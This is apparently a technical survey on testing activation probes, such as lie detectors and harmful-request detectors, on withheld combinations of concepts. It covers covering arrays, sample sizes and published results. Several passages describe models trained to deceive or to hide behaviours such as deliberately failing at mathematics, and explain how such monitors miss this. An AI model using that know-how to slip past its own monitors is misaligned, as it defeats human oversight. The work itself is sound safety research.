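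Some concepts are hard to change in a text without rewriting the rest of it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of how models represent programming constructs, matches two collections of code so that both have the same mix of other constructs, without pairing individual texts. This controls for the factors that the builder has listed and measured, while a careful rewrite can also hold unlisted factors constant.

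A test can also hold the confounder fixed and leave some cells empty. To keep the system prompt from revealing the label, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answers after the flat-earther's prompt, so they did not need false answers from the helpful assistant. For the company, the equivalent would be to compare polite harmful requests with polite harmless ones. A probe that detects only tone would then have an AUROC of about 0.5. That is harder to distinguish from a weak probe's score than the AUROC of 0 it gets when harm and tone always disagree.

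### Choosing which cells to cover

Three binary concepts have eight combinations, but ten have 1,024. A covering array is a list of combinations in which any two concepts take every possible pair of values at least once. For ten binary concepts, six combinations are enough:

| Combination | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
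| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All ten concepts are absent from A. Each is present in three of the other five combinations, and no two concepts have the same three. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so any two concepts occur together in at least one combination. Because the sets differ, each concept also occurs without the other. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) gives the general rule, which dates from the 1970s: N combinations are enough for as many binary concepts as there are ways to choose N/2 things, rounded up, from N − 1. Five combinations are enough for only four concepts. For larger designs, NIST's *Covering Array Tables* has ready-made arrays.

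A pairwise array can miss the problem if a probe fails only on requests that are harmful, polite and in French. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows that, for ten binary concepts, 13 combinations are enough to cover every set of three values. Software testers seldom go much further, because studies described in IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* found that most software faults involve at most three parameters. It is an open question whether most probe failures also involve so few concepts.

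A covering array is better for detecting a failure than for explaining it. Each combination above contains 45 value pairs, any of which could cause a bad result. Fractional factorial designs use more combinations to separate the causes. For example, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studied five design choices in small language models by training 16 of the 32 possible versions. The 16 were chosen so that the average, the five single effects and the ten pairwise effects could be estimated separately from one another, although each pairwise effect is still mixed with a three-way effect.

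The company has so few concepts that it should fill all eight cells. With more concepts, a sensible compromise is to write examples of every combination of the target with its most likely confounders and use a covering array for the rest. Some combinations in the array may already occur in the training data, so the builder should check which are new.

### How researchers choose the training cells

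Researchers studying compositional generalisation usually start with a complete grid of combinations and choose which cells to keep in the training set. That choice greatly affects how hard the test is.

One option is to train on a random fraction of the grid. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) trained probes for image models on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. With ten binary concepts, 10% would be about 102 training cells. In a random sample of that size, each concept occurs about as often with any other concept as without it, so there are no strong confounders. The test combinations are new, but the training data are much better balanced than most real datasets.

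At the other extreme, the training set only has to include every value of every concept. For ten binary concepts, two cells are enough, one with all ten concepts present and one with all ten absent. Every concept is then perfectly confounded with every other.

A third design starts from one anchor cell and adds the cells that differ from it in a single concept, which gives 11 cells for ten binary concepts. For the company, the anchor might be harmless, polite and English. The design would then change one concept at a time, adding a harmful request, a hostile one and a French one. The company already has four cells, but these four would put all the others within reach in Mahajan and colleagues' sense.

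Two other designs lie between these extremes. An earlier paper by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), kept a fixed number of combinations for each value and proved that two per value are enough when concepts add up linearly in the activations. With ten topics and ten languages, that is 20 of the 100 cells, but with two binary concepts it is the whole grid. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) removed a corner of the grid, such as all large hearts, which resembles the gaps in real data more closely than random omissions do.

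Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, compared several ways of withholding combinations on the same systems. The systems write text with requested attributes, such as a sentiment, a topic and a tense. One of them, CTRL, was 3.8 percentage points less accurate on new combinations than on familiar ones when a single combination was withheld. The gap was 7.9 points when half the combinations were withheld and chosen to differ as much as possible from the rest, and 11.9 points when training used the fewest combinations that still included every attribute. They also warn that random splits can grossly underestimate the problem. A test builder should therefore state which combinations were missing from training, because accuracy on new combinations means little without that information.

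### How many examples each cell needs

If a probe's true error rate in a cell is r, the chance that it makes no errors on m independent examples is (1 − r)^m. This chance is 0.05 when r is about 3/m. A cell with no errors in 300 examples therefore has an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With only 100 French requests, the company can show at best that the error rate is below about 3%.

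That confidence applies to one cell at a time. Bounding the error rate at 1% in all four written cells at once, with 95% confidence, takes about 440 error-free examples per cell. Large failures take far fewer examples to find. If the error rate is 10%, 29 examples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. A builder can start with 30 examples per cell and write hundreds only for the cells that pass.

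Near-copies do not count as independent examples. Cao and Wang withheld one grammatical combination, passive sentences with a relative clause, although both constructions occurred separately in training. The withheld part of their data has 42 sentences that are variations on only six designs. The small language model they trained made no errors on them. If the 42 sentences were independent, this would put the error rate below 7%. If all the variations on a design succeed or fail together, there are only six trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 39%.

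### Reporting the results

The builder should set the threshold before the test, then report the accuracy and number of examples for every cell, along with the worst result. Suppose the company's probe is 99% accurate in each of the four familiar cells. In the withheld cells, it gets 97% of hostile harmless requests right in English and 95% in French, but only 88% of polite harmful requests in English and 31% in French. The average over the eight cells is still a tolerable 88%, although the probe misses more than two thirds of the polite harmful requests in French.

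Mahajan and colleagues found a similar contrast on MultiNLI, a benchmark in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. When they removed one combination from the training data, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 68.4% but only 7.5% on the worst group. With no combination removed, accuracy on the worst group was 68.0%.

All the examples in a cell have the same label, so accuracy there means the share of attacks caught or the share of harmless requests not flagged. An AUROC needs two cells, one harmful and one harmless, and the report should name them. The worst result also needs an error margin, because the minimum of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. If eight cells each had 50 examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 84%.

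### Keeping the test cells out of the design

If a builder uses the test cells to choose the layer, the threshold or when to stop training, those cells no longer test the probe on new combinations. The temptation is strong because validation data may barely distinguish between the options. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared layers for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. On familiar data, the middle layer scored 0.58 and the last layer 0.52, but on unfamiliar datasets they scored 0.27 and 0.06.

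Choosing the best of many options also inflates the result. If 30 layers each had a true accuracy of 80% on a 100-example cell, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 88% by luck. Uselis and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the test set to choose each model's stopping point. This is reasonable for finding out what a model could achieve under ideal conditions, but not for validating a probe.

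The remedy is to use different combinations for development and the final test. The company could train probes without the harmful French requests, choose the layer where the probes best separate those requests from harmless French ones, and leave the four written cells unused until the final test. Mahajan and colleagues took the same precaution by removing each withheld combination from both the training and validation data.

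### Unnatural examples

Writing examples for the missing combinations can introduce a new confounder, because they may differ from the collected examples in length, vocabulary or format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) covers all four combinations of prompt type (test question or ordinary request) and format (benchmark or casual). It matches the length distributions of two of the groups and checks the rewritten prompts for leftovers such as "Answer:" fields.

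A simple way to look for such differences is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on short sequences of characters to measure how well surface text predicts the labels without activations. The same kind of classifier can also learn to separate written examples from collected ones. If it succeeds easily, the probe may be reacting to the writing.

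Language models can write examples cheaply, but they tend to reproduce the correlations the builder wants to break. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026), the correlation between two traits was about 0.70 in the generated data and 0.18 in the real data. Telling the model to avoid correlations only lowered it to 0.68. Requesting each cell separately and having people check the labels is probably safer.

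Even real text can become unnatural in a new context. When von Klinski and colleagues put a true answer after the flat-earther's prompt, they created a reply the model would have been unlikely to give. This removed the correlation between truth and the prompt but introduced one between truth and unlikely replies.

### Concepts missing from the list

The table can only reveal gaps in the concepts that the builder has listed. Cody and colleagues found no relationship between coverage and accuracy on rotated digits until they added a factor that changed with rotation. The company's list might omit that the harmful requests came from a forum where people write short messages in slang. If the polite harmful requests in the test were also written in forum slang, the forum's writing style would remain a confounder.

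Leaving out whole datasets is a useful second test, because a new dataset usually differs in many ways that nobody has listed. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes for malicious intent on 28 datasets, tests them on a 29th, and repeats this for each dataset. It concludes that the probes learn a mixture of intent and the surface characteristics of particular datasets. Such a test can expose an unknown confounder but does not identify it, and the held-out dataset may contain no new combination of the concepts the builder cares about most.

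### Public benchmarks

Mahajan and colleagues adapted two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments, to withhold known combinations of concepts, and published their code. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of particular demographic groups. Barin-Pacela and colleagues later wrote, in 2026, that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts, which is too strong if taken literally. But Mahajan and colleagues retrained whole networks instead of fitting probes to frozen activations. Zhong and colleagues' benchmark also withholds combinations of text attributes, but it tests systems that generate text.

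More recent datasets each supply part of what a probe builder needs. Cao and Wang's dataset withholds a combination of grammatical constructions in artificial sentences, and von Klinski and colleagues' separates truth from several confounders in natural text. *KamonBench* (2026) withholds pairs of familiar elements, but in pictures of crests. As of December 2026, there seems to be no standard benchmark for training probes on a language model's activations and testing them on withheld combinations of everyday concepts. For the company in the example, CivilComments is probably the closest substitute, since it has real text, labels for both the target and a confounder, and a published procedure for removing one combination at a time.

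## What such tests have found in language-model probes

There is no standard benchmark, so researchers have built their own tests, mostly for probes that detect lies or harmful requests. Few of these tests change only the combination of concepts. Many also introduce new topics, formats or writing styles, so a low score can have several causes.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran the experiment closest to the two-concept example. A language model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to bits changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

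Jayabahu trained linear probes for the true bit only on ally trials, where the true bit always equals the answer the game requires. This makes the required answer a perfect confounder. On rival trials, the true bit is always the opposite of the required answer. The prompts otherwise differ only in whether they contain the word "ally" or "rival", so the shift is almost purely compositional.

One tested model was a copy of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive every rival. On rival trials, the ally-trained probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000, so the activations still contained the true bit. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The training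 labels were confounded in the same way in all these cases, so the outcome depended on the network's activations, as it did with the factor a in the two-concept example.

Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. For each variant, he compared a probe retrained on that variant's ally trials with one trained once on a reference instruction. For one variant, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. Validation accuracy therefore gave no warning that the retrained probe would fail. The game is artificial, and because the prompt states the bit that the probes decode, they may only be detecting a copy of it that the model retained.

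### Lie detectors and role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors on more natural text. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, and each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The 15 characters include real-world types (such as an astrologer), fictional ones (a wizard from Harry Potter) and historical ones (a medieval physician). Each character denies facts that the same model affirms as the assistant. A human reviewer checked the answers.

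Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as the assistant, even if the character would believe it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. The choice is debatable, since someone who wanted to detect insincerity might call a flat-earther character's claims honest. A probe that followed the character's beliefs would then be working correctly.

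They evaluated eight published linear probes, one of them in two versions, and a new probe of their own. In the first test, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false answers follow the character's. In the second, both follow the character's prompt. The false answers and their prompts are the same in both tests, so any change in AUROC comes from how the probe scores the true answers. The table gives results for six of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in these two tests and three others described below.

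| Probe | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
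| Von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed the instruction-pair probe in 2025. It is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Training leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe mostly learns which instruction preceded the statement. When the answers being compared follow the same persona prompt, its AUROC falls from 0.862 to 0.438, below the 0.5 that a probe reading only the prompt would score.

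*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) introduced the Did-You-Lie probe. The model is asked whether its last message was a lie, and the probe reads the activation at its yes-or-no reply. The probe's AUROC drops from 0.901 to 0.328, so in about two-thirds of pairs it ranks the true answer as less truthful than the false one.

The two published probes that held up best differed from the others in their training data. One was trained on DolusChat, which pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt. The other was trained on true and false statements, with both kinds following the same request. Neither probe's score fell by more than 0.014. This pattern does not hold on every network, since the probe trained on statements fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4 31B.

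Unusual text, such as a true answer after a flat-earther's prompt, does not by itself explain the probes' failures. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by placing both the true and the false answer after the assistant's prompt, where the false one is out of place. The ten probes averaged 0.798 in this test, compared with 0.676 under the shared persona prompt, and Did-You-Lie scored 0.991.

The change from separate prompts to a shared one is almost purely compositional, because the questions and the wording of the answers stay the same. In both tests, the personas differ in topic and format from the probes' training data, much of which consists of short facts about cities or science. Most of the probes still did well in the first test.

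### Reversing one confounder at a time

The last three columns of the table come from tests in which truth always runs against one suspected confounder:

- Likelihood: the model first sees a series of questions with mostly false answers. Each false answer earns a point and each true one earns nothing, which makes a false answer to the next question more likely than a true one.
- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with that belief.
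- Compliance: the model must answer a sum in a given kind of bracket. The correct answer uses the wrong bracket and the incorrect answer uses the right one. Some prompts require square brackets and others require round ones, so the shape of the bracket alone does not reveal which answer is correct.

On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes (counting both versions of the one built on factual statements) had AUROCs between 0.032 and 0.393, meaning they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient right one. The ninth scored 0.956, but it was inverted on the original persona responses, with an AUROC of 0.196. The confounder a probe tracks also varies by network. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on Llama and 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B.

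These tests use arithmetic and simple facts in artificial formats, so for most of the probes the shift is not purely compositional. But a change of format would be more likely to push an AUROC towards 0.5. A score near 0 means that the probe's output depends on something that is strongly negatively correlated with truth in the test.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on examples in which truth and compliance conflict. One training prompt combines an instruction to always answer "No" with a question about whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled as true. The probe was therefore trained on true but disobedient answers, and its perfect score on the compliance test shows that the distinction carries over to a new format. Its score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is stronger evidence, because its training data contain no characters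 of that kind.

The validation data was a poor guide to which layer to use. The selection rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC. For the instruction-pair probe and a probe built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", that would have meant layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, where the probes scored 0.472 and 0.474 under the shared persona prompt. The second was also near chance with separate prompts. An early layer may be enough to tell an "honest" instruction from a "dishonest" one. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose layers 22 and 36 using a separate role-play dataset, so the instruction-pair probe's score of 0.862 depends on information that was not in its validation data.

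The result for Did-You-Lie on Gemma 4 is more worrying. It scored 1.000 with separate prompts and 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Someone who had checked all three named confounders would have had no reason to expect this, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found. One possible confounder, which they did not test, is that the model answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying from the character's point of view. The persona-belief test could miss this because its prompt explicitly permits either reply.

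### Lies in the same words as honest answers

A lie detector can also respond to a reply's wording rather than to whether the reply is a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The replies come from Liars' Bench, a collection of model-generated lies and honest responses. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this part of the benchmark are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916, while the benchmark's instruction-pair probe scored 0.12.

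To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. They tested several directions computed from role-play, where each direction was the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest characters. On Llama's middle layer, none separated the lies from the honest denials better than random directions. One direction had done better on the full set of replies after they added role-play characters who deny what they know, but the improvement came from the wording of the denials.

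They also built a direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, and followed each with the same scripted denial. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so this test controls for wording but not for topic. The role-play and instruction data also differ from the benchmark in format and situation, so the failures on the full set are not purely compositional.

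### What detectors of harmful requests had learned

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained each classifier on the last token's activation in a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model, using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on a random held-out fifth of the same data.

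They then tested probes on three datasets that were absent from training. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and by 56 to 99 points on the harmful prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench. They describe the drops as 15 to 99 points, which leaves out the smallest drops on Dolly.

These are accuracies at one threshold, so a shift in the scores could explain part of the drop, but not all of it. At that threshold, one probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts.

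The new datasets differ from the training data in topic, source and style, so the cause cannot be identified from this experiment alone. Wang and colleagues therefore ran several controls, first training a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, usually above 95%, so the original datasets could be separated without any understanding of harm.

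In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. This test is the paper's closest to a purely compositional shift because it combines harmless content with the phrasing of harmful prompts, although some replacements are unnatural.

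When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes had learned the phrasing of instructions in the harmful datasets. That is plausible, but the recovery is weaker evidence than the earlier failure, because the probes also tended to classify unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. They might therefore classify a rephrased prompt as harmless just because its style is new.

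The probes had also learned to react to alarming words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process. Yet three of the models could tell harmful prompts from safe ones when Wang and colleagues asked them directly, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets.

Changing the layer or using a small neural network instead of a linear classifier did not prevent the failures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, but their evidence does not establish this. All these classifiers were trained on data in which harmful intent went together with particular wording, and changing the classifier cannot remove that confounder.

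### Rankings and thresholds

XSTest can also serve as training data in which alarming words do not reveal the label, because it pairs safe questions with unsafe ones that use the same words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on XSTest for four base models. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model: a chat model and a distilled model, which was further trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

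The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors. The probes still ranked XSTest prompts about as well as before, with changes in AUROC from −0.011 to +0.027. This test changes the network, not the inputs, so it involves no compositional shift, but it shows that a probe can keep working after a considerable change in the activations.

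Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes toxic prompts and benign prompts that sound harmful. Moving from a base model to its successors again changed scores little, by −0.015 to +0.053. Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench lowered them more. On XSTest, where he tested on types of prompt left out of training, the base models' probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 and the best classifier using only the text scored 0.728. On OR-Bench, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640.

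At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A threshold set on XSTest to catch 90% of its unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

OR-Bench has different authors, topics and writing styles, so its results don't isolate the loss caused by new combinations, but they do show that a builder has to check ranking and threshold separately. In an extreme case, Al Zami and colleagues found that an instruction-pair probe at Llama's middle layer ranked the lies about hazardous knowledge well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

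Cooney and colleagues found the same contrast in models they had trained to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately failing at mathematics. The instruction-pair probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

They also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the behaviour. For one behaviour, hiding what the model believes about the user's gender, they tested models that had been prompted rather than trained to do this. The instruction-pair probe was near chance on these models too, so the behaviour itself was hard for it to detect. Did-You-Lie did well on the prompted models but not on the trained ones, which suggests that training had changed the signal it used.

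Thresholds can also fail because they were calculated incorrectly. The original instruction-pair study reported that its probe caught 96% of lies in a role-play dataset at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set this threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the correct calculation, the probe caught 73.2%.

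### Probes that confuse one number with another

Confounding also affects probes for quantities. Takagi and colleagues trained probes to predict facts such as a person's year of birth or a city's population from a language model's activations. They used 1,000 training examples for each quantity, then tested the probes on 402 people and 777 places for which several quantities were known.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe trained on the year a person started working predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years. In a larger sample of 8,094 people, the rank correlation between the two years was 0.98. Examples of people who started work unusually late could distinguish the two years, but such people are rare.

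Takagi and colleagues used partial correlations to test which quantity each probe tracked. Fidelity is how closely a probe tracks its own quantity after controlling for the other. Contamination is how closely it tracks the other quantity after controlling for its own, when the prompt asks for the other quantity. The birth-year probe had a fidelity above 0.3 and a contamination below 0.2, while the work-start probe had a fidelity below 0.2 and a contamination above 0.4.

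The same asymmetry appeared between population and area, which are less closely related. The population probe had a fidelity above 0.7 and a contamination below 0.3, while the area probe had a fidelity below 0.6 and a contamination above 0.4. Takagi and colleagues suggest that the network stores the less familiar quantity mixed with the more familiar one. Alternatively, a probe may partly read whatever number the question asks for. The prompts name the quantity, so such a probe would work on questions about either quantity.

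Irrelevant numbers in the prompt also affected the probes' predictions. When eight other questions with answers came before the target question, the predictions shifted towards the average of those eight answers. The models' own answers shifted too, and more so in smaller models.

These experiments show that a probe can follow the wrong quantity on ordinary data, but none of them tests withheld combinations. The people and places in the main test have the usual correlations between their quantities, so there is no compositional shift, and adding example questions changes the format instead. Under a compositional shift, following the wrong quantity would produce visible errors.

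### Where probes transfer well

Probes sometimes work well on new datasets. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The subject matter differed considerably between datasets, but each contained true and false statements of a similar form.

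The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Ying and colleagues matched these answers with controls that kept the same question and user biography and changed only the user's preferred answer and the model's reply. These test examples differ from the training statements in format as well as in the relation between truth and agreement. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so the activations contained a usable signal.

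A probe can transfer well across topics even if it relies on a confounder that all the topics share. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer for probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on another, such as history. But every lie followed a request to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Because these templates were the same for every topic, a probe that had learned only to tell them apart could have produced the same result.

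Tests with more varied prompts give better evidence. Cooney and colleagues used 64 prompts that encourage lying, with motives ranging from pressure to role-play, and 64 that encourage honesty. The instruction-pair probe was trained on a much narrower set of instructions, but its median balanced accuracy across 31 models was 0.84. The topic, prompts and motives all differed from those in training, but most of the false answers still followed a prompt that encouraged lying, so the test did not fully separate lying from the prompts that encourage it.

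How well a probe transfers can also depend on the network. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained lie detectors on one dataset and used them on another, DolusChat. They worked reasonably well on Llama models, but on Qwen models a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

A probe's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, even within the same network. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) evaluated an instruction-pair probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. It scored 0.984 on lies told to win a game and 0.374 on known facts that the model misstated under pressure. When they trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested it on a random held-out fifth, nine of the ten scored at least 0.993. The datasets differ in topic, format and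 type of deception, so the poor result cannot be attributed to new combinations alone.

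## How to retrain a probe that fails

When a probe fails on new combinations, the activations often still contain the information it needs. For example, probes trained on ally and rival trials together read Jayabahu's secret bit perfectly. The builder can keep the network and the linear probe and change only the training, by adding the missing combinations, reweighting the existing ones, or limiting the directions the probe can use. These changes can work only if some linear probe can read the concept, which is not always true.

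### Adding the missing combinations

The most direct remedy is to collect or write labelled examples of the combination the probe fails on. Von Klinski and colleagues did this for lie detection by training on examples where truth and compliance conflict. The builder has to know which combination is missing, and the new examples have to resemble those the probe will be used on.

If the company from the earlier example retrains its probe on polite harmful requests in English, it can no longer use those requests to test the probe, but it can still use the French ones.

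In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) investigated how many examples a probe needs by training probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes read one layer of Gemma-3-27B and detect one of three concepts: a high-stakes situation, a reply that could harm someone, or a reply that follows the user's instruction. The 14 evaluation sets, four to six per concept, each represent one kind of conversation. The high-stakes sets include clinical documents and doctor–patient dialogues. Each instruction-following set involves a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a document the user supplied.

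Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the training set grew and read off the half-gain size, the number of samples that brings half of the eventual improvement. Three statistics then measure how well one kind of conversation substitutes for another:

- R is the half-gain size for a mixture of all kinds, divided by the half-gain size for the tested kind alone. It is the number of mixed samples that replace one sample of the right kind. R is about 1 if the kinds are interchangeable and about K, the number of kinds, if only the right kind helps.
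- G is the improvement from training on every kind except the tested one, as a share of the improvement from the full mixture.
- T, the transfer AUROC, is the score of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

The table gives medians, with generated conversations before the slash and real ones after it.

| | High-stakes situation | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
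| Number of kinds, K | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half-gain size, right kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| R | 1.2 / 1.5 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 5.3 / 4.7 |
| G | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.51 |
| T | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

The three concepts are about equally easy to learn from samples of the right kind. When the kinds are mixed, instruction following needs much more data than the other two, because training on one kind barely helps with another. For example, a probe trained to spot unjustified refusals learns little about contradicted documents.

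Asking for more data without naming the missing kinds worked badly. When the prompt contained only a definition of instruction following and an example, the average AUROC across the four generators was 0.71 with 590 samples. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, AUROC fell from 0.778 at 80 samples to 0.712 at 590. Listing the six kinds in the prompt raised the four-generator average to 0.84. These results may slightly overstate what a builder with no real data would achieve, because Checkervarty used real conversations from the same sources as the evaluation sets to decide when to stop training.

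### Reading a transfer table before deployment

A builder can measure T without any deployment traffic. The procedure is to list the kinds of conversation the probe should handle, generate labelled examples of each, train one probe per kind and test it on all the others. Here is an invented result for a detector of harmful requests:

| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on code |
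|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | – | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Role-play | 0.94 | – | 0.57 |
| Code | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |

A column shows how well the other kinds prepare a probe for one kind. The averages are 0.92 for questions, 0.90 for role-play and 0.59 for code, so code requests need examples of their own. To turn such an average into a budget, Checkervarty suggests

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R rises in a straight line from 1 at perfect transfer to K at chance. The line gives R = 1.3 for questions and 2.6 for code. If ten samples of the right kind bring half the gain, a mixed set needs about 13 samples for questions and 26 for code. Reaching the plateau takes many more. With the kinds named in the prompt, Checkervarty's high-stakes probes levelled off at 110 to 170 samples, and no instruction probe levelled off before 350.

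The rule came within a factor of two of the measured R on 12 of 14 evaluation sets with real conversations, but on only 8 of 13 with generated ones. Generated data tend to make transfer look better than it is. For refusals of harmless requests, T was 0.90 on generated conversations and 0.56 on real ones, so the rule gave estimates of 2.0 and 5.4 for R. The measured R was 6.3 in both cases. A builder who has only generated data should treat the budget as a minimum.

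A kind of conversation is also broader than a combination of concepts. Kinds differ in topic, format and length at once, and each contains both positive and negative examples. If the harmful requests are hostile and the harmless ones polite in every kind, a probe that detects only tone will have an AUROC close to 1 throughout the table. To expose such a probe, the company can define its kinds by how they combine tone and harm, with hostile harmful and polite harmless requests in one kind, and polite harmful and hostile harmless requests in the other. A tone probe trained on the first will have an AUROC near 0 on the second. The budgeting rule does not apply to scores that far below 0.5.

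### When real examples are scarce

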